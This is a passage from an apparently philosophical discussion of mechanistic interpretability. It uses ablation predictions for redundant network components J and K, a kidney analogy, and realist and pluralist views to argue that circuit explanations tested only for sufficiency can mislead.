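| Experiment with the word present | Prediction if only J matters | Prediction if either is enough | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove K | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove J | 0 | 1 | 1 |
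| Remove both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both explanations also correctly predict no output when the word is absent, so they predict the network's ordinary behaviour equally well. But someone who trusts the explanation with only J and deletes J will not remove the behaviour. They would discover this only if they tested the edited network on inputs to which K responds.

The search for circuits in the XOR networks would not have exposed the mistake, because it tested only whether each circuit was sufficient on its own. To expose it, researchers would have to delete one circuit and keep the rest of the network, as they did with Pythia.

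A realist would correctly say that the explanation with only J is false. A pluralist cannot defend it as the answer to a different question, because it wrongly implies that removing J would stop the behaviour, although "J is sufficient" remains true. Keeping only what the circuits share also fails here, since a circuit through J and a circuit through K may have nothing in common between the input and the output. The shared claim would have to be that the behaviour needs at least one of J and K.

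Human kidneys are similar. Either one can regulate the concentration of the blood plasma by itself, so removing one leaves this function intact. Craver and colleagues still count both kidneys as components, and accept that blocking one at a time cannot show that they are. In the network, stimulation can be more informative. When the word is absent, setting either J or K to 1 produces the output.

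Researchers would have to disable components in combination to find out what removes the behaviour. Twenty candidate components have more than a million combinations, so researchers would need a causal model to choose which to try.
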